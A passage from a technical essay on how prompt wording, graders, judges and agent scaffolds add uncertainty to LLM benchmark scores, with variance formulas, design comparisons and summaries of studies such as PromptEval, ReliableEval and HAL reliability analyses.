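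Whether 4 points is a realistic spread between prompts depends on the test and on how different the prompts are. *From Canonical to Complex* (2025) tried 17 prompts on thermodynamics questions, with three runs each, and average accuracy ranged from 36% to 54%. Some of that range is noise, since each average had a standard error of about 3 points. Seventeen normally distributed averages that span 18 points would typically have a standard deviation of about 5, and removing the noise leaves roughly 4. The prompts asked for quite different styles of reasoning, so rewordings of a single prompt might have produced a smaller spread.

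Small changes to a prompt can matter more than that. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) reports accuracy on two sets of questions about videos when the prompt contained a single worked example. Across five choices of example, the standard deviation of accuracy was 6.8 points on one set and 5.7 on the other. The first of the five appeared to improve accuracy on one set by 16 points, but the average improvement over all five was 6 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. When the prompt contained several examples, and one anomalous choice was excluded, the standard deviations fell to 2.0 and 0.9 points.

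In other cases the prompt hardly matters. Messing found accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3% across four prompts on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. If the standard deviation between prompts were 1 point, the standard error in the running example would be 3.6 instead of 3.5, a negligible difference. With 2,000 tasks, however, the coverage of B would still drop to about 85%.

Other factors can matter more than the prompt. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) includes a case where differences between subjects mattered more than differences between prompts. In *Beyond statistical significance* (2025), one 7-billion-parameter model's scores on the same reading test had a standard deviation of 8.9 points across languages, while the average standard error within a language was 0.9 points. The standard error from a single language would therefore leave out nearly all of the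 uncertainty in a claim about all the languages.

### Why one prompt cannot show the spread

Results from a single prompt are not enough to estimate the between-prompt variance, so the evaluator cannot add it to the usual variance. Suppose that in one case every prompt gives 60%. In another, prompts average 52% with a standard deviation of 8 points, and the evaluator happened to pick one that gives 60%. If the model's chance of solving each task with the evaluator's prompt is the same in both cases, then any pattern of successes and failures is as likely in one case as in the other. No calculation on the results can therefore distinguish the two cases, whether the evaluator runs 200 tasks or 200,000.

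The between-prompt variance is not identified, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind could not determine it. The results determine the sum B + *b*, but not the value of either term. The variance between tasks is identified, because the evaluator ran many tasks.

The corrections that work for tasks fail when there is only one prompt. Treating the prompt as a cluster puts all 200 tasks into one cluster. Their differences from the overall average add up to zero, so the clustered formula gives a standard error of zero. A cluster bootstrap also gives zero, because it draws the same prompt every time. Qiu demonstrates the problem with public results from 129 systems on SWE-bench Verified, treating repositories as clusters. When 40 tasks came from eight repositories, the cluster bootstrap's 95% interval contained the score on the full benchmark 91% of the time. This fell to 82% with four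 repositories, 53% with two, and 0% with one. With one repository, the usual interval, which ignores repositories, still contained the full-benchmark score 83% of the time, because repositories differ fairly little.

A hierarchical Bayesian model would avoid the zero and produce a plausible-looking interval for B, but with only one prompt, its assumed spread between prompts comes almost entirely from the prior. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* similarly warns that when some groups of results on a leaderboard have no models or scaffolds in common, priors can produce estimates but can't replace the missing evidence.

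With a second prompt, the variance between prompts can be estimated, but only very imprecisely. Even with enough tasks to make the noise in each score negligible, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation between prompts would run from about half the estimate to 32 times it.

Earlier evaluations are the other source of information. Qiu used the results of ten randomly chosen systems to predict how much more the scores of the other 119 would vary when their tasks came from fewer repositories. With two or more repositories, the prediction was within 3% of the median. An evaluator with one prompt could similarly use the spread between prompts from other models that had been tested with many. That spread might be right for a typical model but wrong for the one being evaluated. In Qiu's data, the correlation between tasks from the same repository ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 across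 the middle 90% of systems.

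## Averaging over prompts and graders

An evaluator who ran one prompt does not know *b*, the number of points by which that prompt raised or lowered the score. If she wants B, the model's average over a population of prompts, then *b* is a nuisance parameter. She can set *b* to the value that best fits the results, or she can marginalise over it, which means averaging over all the values it might have and giving more weight to the more plausible ones.

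### Averaging or the best fit

Let *L*(B, *b*) be the likelihood, the probability of the observed results for given values of B and *b*. Marginalisation requires a probability distribution π(*b*) for the prompt effect and replaces the likelihood with its average:

*L*ᵢₙₜ(B) = ∫ *L*(B, *b*) π(*b*) d*b*.

The profile likelihood does without π(*b*). For each possible value of B, it uses the *b* that makes the results most probable:

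*L*ₚ(B) = max *L*(B, *b*), with the maximum over all *b*.

Berger, Liseo and Wolpert (1999), in *Integrated likelihood methods for eliminating nuisance parameters*, say that averaging is perhaps the least studied way to remove a nuisance parameter because statisticians tend to see it as a by-product of Bayesian analysis. They argue that the averaged likelihood deserves attention in its own right, especially with default priors, which analysts use when they want to add little information of their own.

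In the running example, the profile likelihood cannot narrow down B, because for every value of B some *b* brings B + *b* to 60%, and all these pairs fit equally well. Averaging gives a usable answer because π(*b*) makes large prompt effects improbable. If prompt effects are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation *τ*, and B has a flat prior, the 95% credible interval for B is 60% plus or minus 1.96 × √(0.0012 + *τ*²), where 0.0012 is the sampling variance, 0.24/200.

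| Assumed spread between prompts (*τ*) | Half-width | Interval for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 6.8 points | 53% to 67% |
| 2 points | 7.8 points | 52% to 68% |
| 4 points | 10.4 points | 50% to 70% |
| 8 points | 17.1 points | 43% to 77% |

All four rows use the same 200 results, so the intervals differ in width only because the assumed spread differs. An analyst who can't settle on a value of *τ* can average over it as well. If she gives equal weight to 2, 4 and 8 points, the interval's half-width is about 13 points. This accounts for her uncertainty about the spread, but she still has to assume the weights.

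With several prompts, best-fit methods also give usable intervals, but these can be too narrow. Suppose the evaluator runs five prompts on so many tasks that the noise in each score is negligible. The scores average 60% and have a standard deviation of 4 points. The nuisance parameter is now *τ*, the standard deviation across the whole population of prompts. Fixing *τ* at its best-fitting value, 3.6 points, gives an interval with a half-width of 3.1 points. The profile likelihood, which refits *τ* for each value of B, gives 3.8 with the usual cut-off. Averaging over *τ* with a common default prior, proportional to 1/*τ*, gives 5.0. If prompt effects are normal, these intervals contain B about 85%, 90% and 95% of the time, respectively. Best-fit methods understate the uncertainty here because five scores are too few to estimate *τ* precisely.

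### A model for tasks and prompts

An analyst with results from several prompts can estimate the spread together with everything else in a hierarchical model. She starts by giving each combination of task *i* and prompt *v* its own probability of success:

log(*pᵢᵥ*/(1 − *pᵢᵥ*)) = *μ* + *αᵢ* + *φᵥ*.

Here *μ* is the overall level, *αᵢ* is how easy the task is and *φᵥ* is the effect of the prompt. This is NIST's model with a term added for the prompt. The task and prompt effects are both random effects, meaning random draws, here from normal distributions with mean zero and unknown standard deviations. The analyst chooses priors for *μ* and the two standard deviations, and software draws thousands of combinations of all the unknowns from the posterior. For each combination, she calculates the chance of success averaged over new tasks and new prompts. These averages form the posterior for B,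 and the middle 95% of them is the credible interval, so she doesn't need to solve the integral directly.

The model also improves the estimate for each prompt through partial pooling. One could take each prompt's score at face value, or assume that all prompts have the same effect and use only the overall average. Partial pooling gives a compromise. On the ordinary scale of scores it is approximately

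estimate = overall average + *w* × (prompt's own score − overall average), with *w* = *τ*²/(*τ*² + *s*²),

where *s* is the standard error of the prompt's own score. Suppose a prompt scores 68% on 200 tasks, the overall average is 60% and *τ* is 4 points. Then *w* is 0.57, and the estimate for this prompt is 64.6%. If the prompt had scored 68% on only 20 tasks, *w* would be 0.12 and the estimate 60.9%, because a score from 20 tasks could easily be luck.

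*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), an earlier proposal from AISI, recommends models of this kind for AI evaluations and provides software to fit them. Its basic equation has the same left-hand side, with a sum of predictors on the right, *β*₀ + *β*₁*X*₁ + … + *βₖXₖ*. The analyst can include prompts and scaffolds among the sources of variation. The framework is designed partly for evaluations with fewer than 20 results each, since a single task on some agent benchmarks can cost hundreds of dollars. In such a model, a low score on one reasoning benchmark helps to estimate the score on another. With a t-test, the analyst has to average repeated attempts first, which discards the variation between them.

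An analyst who is unsure whether prompts matter can fit the model with and without a prompt term and compare how well each version should predict new data. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that the analyst has to choose the priors and that checking the fit takes more work than a t-test. They also state that the method handles datasets of any size. With only two or three prompts, however, the prior still strongly influences the estimated spread among them.

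### How to divide 1,000 calls

Suppose the evaluator can make up to 1,000 calls to the model and has at least 1,000 tasks. A mark has a variance of 0.24 under any one prompt. Differences between tasks account for 0.16 of this, and the other 0.08 comes from chance in the answers and from interactions between task and prompt, where a wording helps on some tasks and hurts on others. The variance between prompts is 0.0016, which is a standard deviation of 4 percentage points.

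| Design | Variance of the score around B | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt on 1,000 tasks | 0.24/1,000 + 0.0016 | 4.3 points |
| Five prompts on the same 200 tasks | 0.16/200 + 0.08/1,000 + 0.0016/5 | 3.5 points |
| Five prompts, each on 200 different tasks | 0.24/1,000 + 0.0016/5 | 2.4 points |
| A new prompt for each of 1,000 tasks | (0.24 + 0.0016)/1,000 | 1.6 points |

Running five prompts on the same 200 tasks gives a smaller error than running one prompt on 1,000 tasks, and spreading the five prompts over all 1,000 tasks reduces the error further. The worst use of 1,000 runs is to run one prompt five times on each of 200 tasks, which gives an error between 5.0 and 5.3 points, depending on how much of the 0.08 is chance.

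If every task gets a freshly drawn prompt, the marks are independent draws from the combined population of tasks and prompts, and the ordinary standard error is correct for B. In the running example, using 200 different prompts instead of one would have made the usual interval of 53% to 67% valid for B, with no assumption about *τ* and no extra calls. However, someone would have to write the prompts, and no one could tell from the results which wordings were bad.

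If the evaluator runs the same tasks under every prompt, the difficulty of the tasks cancels when she compares prompts, so she gets a better estimate of the spread between them. But with five prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the spread still runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, even when noise is negligible.

### The whole distribution of scores

An average over prompts doesn't show how badly a model might do with an unlucky wording. In *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024), Polo, Xu and colleagues proposed PromptEval, which estimates the full distribution of scores across a large set of prompt templates. They suggest reading the distribution's 95th percentile as what an expert prompt engineer could achieve, and its 5th as what a user without that skill might get.

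Running 100 templates on every task would cost 100 times as much as an ordinary evaluation, so PromptEval runs only a small sample of the combinations, balanced so that each template and each task appears about equally often. It then fits the model

P(success) = 1/(1 + exp(−(*θᵢ* − *βⱼ*))),

where *θᵢ* describes template *i* and *βⱼ* the difficulty of task *j*. In the more elaborate versions, *θᵢ* depends on features of the template's text, so results from one template also inform the estimates for similar ones. For each template, the method keeps the marks it has, fills in the missing ones with predicted probabilities and averages them all. On MMLU, this estimated the percentiles across 100 templates accurately for the price of two ordinary evaluations, and over three benchmarks the price was two to four. The extreme percentiles needed more data than the median.

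Polo and colleagues also ran all 100 templates in full, with 15 open models on each of MMLU's 57 subjects. Averaged over subjects, the template made relatively little difference, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every template. Within a single subject, the best and worst templates typically differed by about 10 points. The extremes of 100 values lie far apart, so if the scores were normally distributed, this range would correspond to a standard deviation of only about 2 points. The models did not agree on which templates were good, so an evaluator can't find the best wording on one model and assume that it suits another.

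*ReliableEval* asks how many prompts are enough. Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, consider all rewordings and reformattings of a prompt that preserve its meaning and treat them as equally likely. They call an evaluation with *n* of these prompts reliable if

P(|sample value − true value| > *ε*) < *δ*

for both the mean and the variance of the score over prompts. They propose *ε* = 0.01 and *δ* = 0.1, so the mean should be within one percentage point with a probability of at least 90%. In practice, the evaluator runs a reference model with many prompts, 100 in their experiments, and finds the smallest *n* for which random subsets come close enough to the full set. She then uses that *n* for the other models.

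With a spread of 4 points and negligible noise from tasks, the condition on the mean would require about 44 prompts. The condition on the variance is much weaker if scores run from 0 to 1, because a spread of 4 points is then a variance of 0.0016, and even an estimate of zero would be within the margin of 0.01. An evaluator who wants to know the spread should set a separate, tighter margin for it.

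Lior and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on three benchmarks. The score distributions often overlapped so much that someone could have picked a prompt to support almost any ranking. The number of prompts needed varied with the benchmark and the model. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model needed at least as many prompts as the 70-billion-parameter version, so the number found on a cheap model may be enough for an expensive one, though this evidence comes from a single pair of related models.

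### When the judges disagree

The same reasoning applies to a single judge, whose leniency or severity affects every mark. The wording of the judge's instructions matters too. Polo and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini 100 versions of its grading instructions and had it judge four models of similar ability. The ranking of the models changed in 36% of the versions.

Messing puts all of these sources into one framework, which he calls total evaluation error. It builds on generalizability theory, a branch of educational statistics that separates the effects of pupils, questions and examiners. The evaluator first runs a small pilot in which every task meets every prompt and every judge. A mixed model then estimates the variance components, including those for interactions. Without the terms for temperature, the variance of an average over *N* tasks, *V* prompts, *M* judges and *R* repeats is

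σ²(task)/*N* + σ²(prompt)/*V* + σ²(judge)/*M*
+ σ²(task × prompt)/(*NV*) + σ²(task × judge)/(*NM*) + σ²(prompt × judge)/(*VM*)
+ σ²(other)/(*NVM*) + σ²(repeat)/(*NVMR*).

Each component shrinks only with the number of conditions of its own kind. Putting other values of *N*, *V*, *M* and *R* into the formula is a design study, a calculation of how precise a proposed evaluation would be. (What different designs cost is a separate matter.)

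In his coverage simulation, Messing compared six ways of calculating intervals, from one that ignores prompts and judges to one that includes every component, using 1,000 simulated evaluations for each number of tasks. The three most complete versions had practically the same coverage, so leaving out the smallest components made no visible difference. In two applications to real data, one on safety and one on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

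The safety application uses AILuminate, a benchmark from MLCommons, the organisation that funded Messing's work. Three judges decided whether each of 141 responses from four models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, was safe. The judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average, and interactions between task and judge for another 16.7%. Differences between tasks within a hazard category contributed 20.8%, and the wording of the prompt less than 0.5%.

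This last figure applies only to the wording of the judges' instructions. The responses being judged stayed the same throughout, so the result does not show how the wording of prompts to the tested models affects safety scores. Interactions between prompt and judge still made up 12.4% of the variance. Rewording the instructions made some judges more lenient and others more severe. These effects largely cancelled in the average across judges, but they would not cancel for an evaluator who used only one judge.

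The finding about judges is more robust, though it rests on only three judges. When Messing left out each judge in turn, the terms that involve judges still made up 68% to 83% of the variance, compared with 73% for the full panel. Most of the disagreement concerned a few borderline responses, since 94% of the verdicts were "safe". Averaging over judges reduces the variance but doesn't correct a bias that they share. If all three are too lenient, their average will be too lenient as well, and only a comparison with trusted labels would show it.

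Messing had three judges, each with five sets of instructions, decide 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers is better. He then simulated evaluators who used one judge and one set of instructions. With 2,000 matches, their 95% intervals contained the average over all 15 combinations only 78% of the time. The corrected intervals contained it at least 95% of the time, but this is an easy test for them because they also allow for judges outside the panel, while the average includes only judges in it. The human votes provide better evidence. Averaging over the combinations raised agreement with the voters from 67.0% to 72.5% when judges scored each answer from 1 to 5, but only from 68.3% to 69.6% when they picked the better answer directly.

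A single judge and wording also make a leaderboard easier to exploit. A developer could submit many versions of a model and publish only the best result, which is partly luck. On these matches, submitting 27 versions would gain an expected 56 points on the leaderboard's Elo scale with a single judge and wording, and 32 points with the average over all 15 combinations.

On MMLU, which needs no judge, questions accounted for about 80% of the variance and prompts for 2.7%. Messing's design study therefore recommended adding questions first, and new prompts only once all 200 questions were in use. With one prompt, precision eventually stopped improving as the budget grew. With several prompts, the error kept falling, and at the largest budgets it was about half the error with one prompt.

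### Which prompts belong in the average

All of these methods require a population of prompts, and researchers haven't agreed on one. Lior and colleagues give every meaning-preserving variant the same weight. This is simple, but real users don't choose their wording that way, and a list of variants can contain hundreds that differ only in spacing. Polo and colleagues leave the choice of prompts open. Messing warns that a pilot's recommendations depend on which prompts and judges it included.

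The lack of an agreed population of prompts is a good reason to reject any claim to have found *the* uncertainty due to prompts, but a weaker reason to report only one prompt. Reporting one prompt also means choosing a population, in which a single wording has all the weight, and few readers would choose that population. A company with records of its users' requests can sample prompts from them. Other evaluators can list their prompts and publish the score for each, so that readers can apply their own weights.

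Exchangeability is a more serious difficulty. Averaging assumes that prompts inside and outside the sample are like draws from one population, so that any could stand in for another. Of the four templates that Epoch AI found for GPQA-Diamond, two ask the model to reason and two don't. Their average score would describe neither way of using the model. Messing requires prompt variants to share the task, content, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method, which rules out this mixture.

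Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, propose that the evaluator decide whether to average over versions of a test condition before looking at the data. She should report each version separately if the reported result names the condition, as in "two-shot accuracy" (accuracy when two solved examples precede the question). If the result doesn't name the condition and the versions are exchangeable, she should average over them.

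Li and Ni tested models on 2,365 science questions from ARC-Easy with 16 prompts, which combined four wordings with four orders of the answer options. Without examples in the prompt, Llama-3.2-3B scored 3.8 points higher than Qwen2-1.5B. With two examples, Qwen2-1.5B scored 16.6 points higher. A reader who saw only the average of these two results, a lead of 6.4 points for Qwen2-1.5B, would not know that the ranking had reversed. Among 270 comparisons of models on four benchmarks, they found 16 such reversals, and an analysis that averaged the two settings gave a single winner in 15 of them.

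Most of the reversals involved Llama-3.2-3B. Its drop on ARC disappeared when the examples were given as earlier conversation turns instead of in the question itself. The models are also small, so reversals may well be rarer in frontier models, but the rule doesn't depend on how common they are. Li and Ni advise reporting the settings separately when in doubt, since separating two that agree only loses some precision.

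Differences in wording alone look more like random draws. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) classified 50 judge prompts by six features, such as length, choice of verb and the role assigned to the judge, and reports that none of the six explained how well different judges agreed any better than a random grouping would. If an evaluator can't tell in advance which wordings will give different results, she has some justification for treating them as exchangeable. However, the random groupings had only five paraphrases each, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

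### How much of the spread comes from grading

Prompt sensitivity may be partly caused by the grading. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) ran seven models with 12 prompt templates on six benchmarks and graded the answers in two ways. The first was each benchmark's usual method, which for multiple choice compares the probabilities the model gives the answer options, without reading a written answer. In the second, a judge checked the model's written answer against the correct one.

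On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a 9-billion-parameter model, ranged from 25% to 90% across prompt templates under the usual grading method, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The average correlation between rankings of the four open models under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, where the usual method already recognises equivalent expressions, rankings were equally stable under both methods, with a correlation of 0.96. The instability therefore came from rigid grading, and using a judge is only one way to fix it.

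In a similar case, Messing tested a fifth MMLU prompt that omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, and the output limit cut off many of the responses. He excluded that prompt. If he had kept it and counted the cut-off responses as wrong, the share of the variance due to prompts would have risen from 2.7% to 70%, and most of the apparent sensitivity to prompts would have come from one badly written prompt.

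An evaluator should therefore repair a faulty grader before measuring the remaining spread across prompts. Averaging over prompts with a faulty grader mixes the model's ability with the grader's failures, and the result may still have a small error bar. Standard scoring can also be at fault with larger models. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) tested four open-weight models with 70 to 120 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in English and Spanish. Scoring each option by its most probable paraphrase, instead of its original wording, reduced the gaps between the two languages.

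The template can still affect individual answers, so Hua and colleagues go too far if they mean that models hardly react to it. In a sample checked by people, with 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates, the answers to 73% of the questions were all right or all wrong. On GPQA-Diamond, with answers from Gemma-2, this was true of only 52%, so for nearly half the questions the template could determine whether the answer was right. The average score can still be stable, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. Rankings on GPQA-Diamond also remained less stable even with the judge, with a correlation of 0.50 for the four open models.

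Replacing a rigid grader with a judge also adds the judge's own variation. Hua and colleagues tried two judges on ARC-Challenge, and each model's average accuracy differed by less than a point between the two. But these judges were given the correct answers. In AILuminate, where a judge has to decide what counts as safe, the choice of judge was the largest source of variance.

Measurements on newer models show both stability and large shifts. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) studied decisions about whether to attend first to a living being or an object. Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote each of 285 questions once, and two other models checked that the meaning had not changed, leaving 262 pairs. None of the four tested models showed a statistically reliable shift in its choices. This suggests that rewording has little effect on average. It is weaker evidence about templates, because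 each question had its own rewrite and effects in opposite directions could cancel. A single template applies to every question, so its effect can't cancel in this way.

*AlienBench* (2026) measures the novelty of the creatures that models invent for another planet. It scored each wording of its prompt separately and found a large difference. One model averaged 5.16 with the original prompt and between 5.27 and 7.97 with five paraphrases, which changed only the verb and the terms for the creature and the planet. Testing only the original prompt would have given the lowest of the six scores. Each paraphrase had only ten responses, so some of the difference is noise.

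Messing also cites BrittleBench, a 2026 benchmark on which prompt changes that preserve meaning explain nearly half of the variance in performance. That is far more than the 2.7% he found on MMLU, but these shares depend on what else varied in each experiment and don't translate into a number of points.

In the running example, *τ* should therefore depend on how the evaluator graded the 200 tasks. If the answers were short and the grader accepted every correct form, the evidence suggests a spread of 1 or 2 points between reasonable prompts. The half-width for B would then be 7 or 8 points, little more than the usual 6.8. If one judge graded open-ended answers, a spread of 4 points between prompts and another 4 between judges would be plausible, and the half-width would be 13 points. Neither half-width allows for a change of scaffold.

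## How much the scaffold matters

An evaluator could treat the scaffold like the prompt, by giving it its own effect, assuming a spread for that effect and averaging over scaffolds. The formula would hardly change, but she would know much less about what spread to assume, because few people have run one model with more than a handful of scaffolds.

### Why scaffolds are harder to average over than prompts

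A language model can reword a prompt 100 times in a few minutes, but someone has to build and debug each scaffold. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) notes that METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for just two of the models in one study. Most comparisons therefore include only two or three scaffolds. Even if three scaffolds' scores were drawn at random from a normal distribution and measured without noise, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation between scaffolds would run from about half the estimate to about six times it.

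People build scaffolds for a purpose, often together with the benchmark, so scaffolds aren't random draws. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public comparison run by researchers at Princeton University, typically pairs a general-purpose scaffold with one or two made for the specific benchmark. It is hard to say what population these scaffolds come from, and a company's own scaffold may resemble none of them.

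The effect of a scaffold also depends on the model. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) tested three frontier models with four scaffolds, using the word broadly to include added instructions. One scaffold included an instruction to help users check the model's answers. Raters scored 180 transcripts without knowing which scaffold had produced each one. With this scaffold, one model got top marks for helping users check its answers and another model's marks stayed the same, so the average effect would describe neither model.

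### Ranking models and ranking systems

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* measures this dependence using 29,923 runs from HAL, which cover nine benchmarks, 54 models and 13 scaffolds (the same model at two reasoning efforts counts as two models). It uses generalizability theory, which Messing also used for prompts and judges. The method starts by defining the object of measurement, the thing whose differences count as signal. If a model works unusually well with one particular scaffold, someone choosing a complete system should count that advantage as signal, because she gets the scaffold too, but someone ranking the models themselves should count it as noise.

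For each benchmark, the analysis splits the log-odds of solving a task into an overall level and six random effects:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = level + task + model + scaffold + (task × model) + (task × scaffold) + (model × scaffold).

Each effect has its own variance. With *N* tasks and *K* scaffolds, the reliability of a ranking of models is

σ²(model) / [σ²(model) + σ²(task × model)/*N* + σ²(model × scaffold)/*K* + σ²(other)/(*NK*)].

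This is the squared correlation between the models' measured results and their universe scores, the part of the results that should persist with new tasks and scaffolds. It excludes the scaffold's own variance because a scaffold that helps every model equally doesn't change their ranking. When the thing being measured is a fixed system, meaning a model together with its scaffold, the scaffold and model × scaffold variances count as signal, and only the terms that involve tasks are noise.

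Across the nine benchmarks, ranking reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for fixed systems but from 0.148 to 0.841 for the underlying models. Six of the benchmarks illustrate these ranges.

| Benchmark | Models | Models, with unlimited tasks | Fixed systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing published research) | 0.841 | 0.892 | 0.972 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 0.811 | 0.840 | 0.975 |
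| τ-bench Airline (customer service) | 0.572 | 0.669 | 0.944 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (repairing software) | 0.543 | 0.552 | 0.993 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 0.318 | 0.325 | 0.990 |
| Online-Mind2Web (using websites) | 0.148 | 0.153 | 0.974 |

Part of the contrast between models and systems follows from the definitions, because variance from the scaffold counts as noise in evaluating a model but as signal in evaluating a system. The data show how large that variance is.

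Adding tasks would barely improve reliability. As *N* grows, the terms divided by *N* shrink toward zero, but σ²(model × scaffold)/*K* does not change. Even with unlimited tasks, the largest gain on any benchmark was 0.097, on τ-bench Airline. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, models accounted for about 14% of the variance and the interaction between model and scaffold for about 13%. With one scaffold, reliability therefore levels off at roughly 14/(14 + 13), or 0.52, close to the posterior median of 0.552 in the table. With three scaffolds, it would level off at about 0.77.

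The study also estimates how similarly two scaffolds would rank the same models on the same tasks. This inter-scaffold reliability was 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, with a 95% interval from 0.631 to 0.947. On Online-Mind2Web it was 0.151, but the interval runs from 0.004 to 0.577, so the two scaffolds might agree moderately well or hardly at all.

I trust the general pattern more than any of these numbers. Each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, and eleven of the thirteen appeared on only one benchmark each. For SWE-bench Verified Mini, estimates of the scaffold's own share of the variance ranged from 7% to 65% across five methods, partly because the methods measure it on different scales. Frontier models also tend to be close in ability, which makes any ranking of them less reliable, however good the benchmark is.

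A ranking is also an easier target than a score. For "120 of 200", a scaffold that raises every model by ten points matters a great deal, even though it wouldn't change the order of any leaderboard. The reliability of a score therefore needs a larger denominator:

σ²(model) + [σ²(task) + σ²(task × model)]/*N* + [σ²(scaffold) + σ²(model × scaffold)]/*K* + [σ²(task × scaffold) + σ²(other)]/(*NK*).

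In a separate, illustrative analysis, this absolute reliability was lower than the reliability of rankings on all nine benchmarks and close to zero on several. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* concludes that the HAL data can't support reliable absolute scores. Low reliability doesn't show how large the error is in percentage points, though, because reliability depends on the size of the error relative to the differences between models. It can be near zero because the error is large or because the models are nearly equal.

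### Safety scores under four configurations

HAL's scaffolds were built by many people for many purposes. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, instead ran the same questions through four configurations of his own:

- a direct call to the model
- ReAct, a loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools
- a multi-agent scaffold, in which a second copy of the model criticises the answer and the first may revise it
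- map-reduce, which splits the question into parts, has the model answer each part separately, and combines the results

Six models answered questions from four safety tests. These covered social bias, common misconceptions, sycophancy (agreeing with the user to please them) and the refusal of harmless or harmful requests. After exclusions, 60,112 scored runs remained.

Averaged over models and tests, 75.9% of answers were safe with a direct call. ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered this by 0.8 points, within the two-point margin that Gringras had set in advance. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1).

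The result for ReAct is weak evidence that agent scaffolds are harmless in general. This version called the model again only after a tool call, and about three-quarters of the runs had none, so in most runs the scaffold amounted to one call with a longer instruction. The multi-agent average combines larger changes in opposite directions. Accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on bias questions where the passage contained the answer, while the score for avoiding common misconceptions rose from 83.5% to 87.6%.

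Map-reduce seems to have changed the test itself. Three of the four tests were multiple-choice, but when the model split up a question, the parts usually lacked the answer options. Gringras restored the options on 200 questions. This recovered between 40% and 91% of the lost points for four models, but none of the 7.5 points Llama 4 had lost on those questions. The repair also changed the instructions, so it can't show exactly how much of the fall came from the missing options. A company that runs its model this way would still see the lower scores, but they aren't good evidence that the model itself has become less safe.

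The effects by model matter most for a reader with a single score.

| Model | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (without the sycophancy test) | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |

On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The average change across the models was 0.4 points and not statistically significant. Anyone who saw only that average would conclude that map-reduce has no effect on sycophancy.

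Gringras built the software mainly with the help of Opus 4.6, which was also one of the models he tested. He reports that excluding Opus 4.6 shrinks the fall under map-reduce to 5.6 points, but the fall remains clear. It also held in all 18 of his main alternative analyses.

He also calculates that the scaffold explains only 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15.1% for the choice of test. Even this small share matters for an average score, because most of the variation in right-or-wrong results comes from individual questions and averages out. The variance of a single result here is about 0.19, and 0.5% of that corresponds to a standard deviation of 3 percentage points between configurations. With 200 tasks, this is almost as large as the ordinary standard error, and adding more tasks doesn't reduce it.

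### Scaffolds for longer tasks

A scaffold does more when a task requires searching the web, opening files and running code. GAIA consists of such tasks. Starace used 139 of them, 53 at the easiest level and 86 at the next. Five models attempted each task three times with ReAct, with a scaffold that divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and with one that writes a complete plan before acting. He measured the gap between each model's best and worst scaffold.

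At the harder level, the gaps were 20 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 17 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14 for Claude Opus 4.7, 10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 6 for GPT-5.5. Each gap is a maximum minus a minimum, so noise alone would produce one. The gap for GPT-5.5 may therefore be mostly noise.

Starace's main figure is a gap of 28 points for Opus. It leaves out runs affected by a software defect, which mostly interrupted the two planning scaffolds. Counting those runs as failures gives the 14 points above. The lower figure counts a defect in other software against the scaffolds, and the higher one may leave out harder tasks if these were more likely to trigger the defect. ReAct also had a different browsing tool from the other two scaffolds, so comparisons with ReAct combine the effects of the tool and the scaffold. All the models ran with their reasoning mode off, though most people would turn it on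 for such work.

The results don't support Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. At the harder level, after he removed the affected runs, Opus gained more from the planning scaffolds than the other two Claude models did. The three-role scaffold did better than ReAct for the Claude models at this level, but not for Gemini or GPT-5.5. An evaluator therefore can't assume that results will stop depending on the scaffold as models improve.

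A reader may also find two scores for the same model on the same test. For example, a model might score 60% with a standard harness used for every developer's models, and 90% with a harness that uses features built by the model's developer to manage what the model keeps in its context.

Both scores can be right, because each measures a version of estimand A for a different configuration. The first would be better for comparing models, and the second more relevant to a customer who will use the developer's features. Their average, 75%, would not suit either purpose. The two scores also can't show whether the second harness is better in general or only suits this model. Finding out would require running other models with it, which is difficult when a harness relies on one developer's features.

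### Borrowing a scaffold spread from other models

The evaluator with 120 successes out of 200 tested one model with one scaffold, so she can't estimate the spread between scaffolds from her results. She could take an estimate from one of these studies and use it as a prior. The table shows how that would change her interval for B, the model's average over a population of scaffolds, ignoring differences between prompts and graders.

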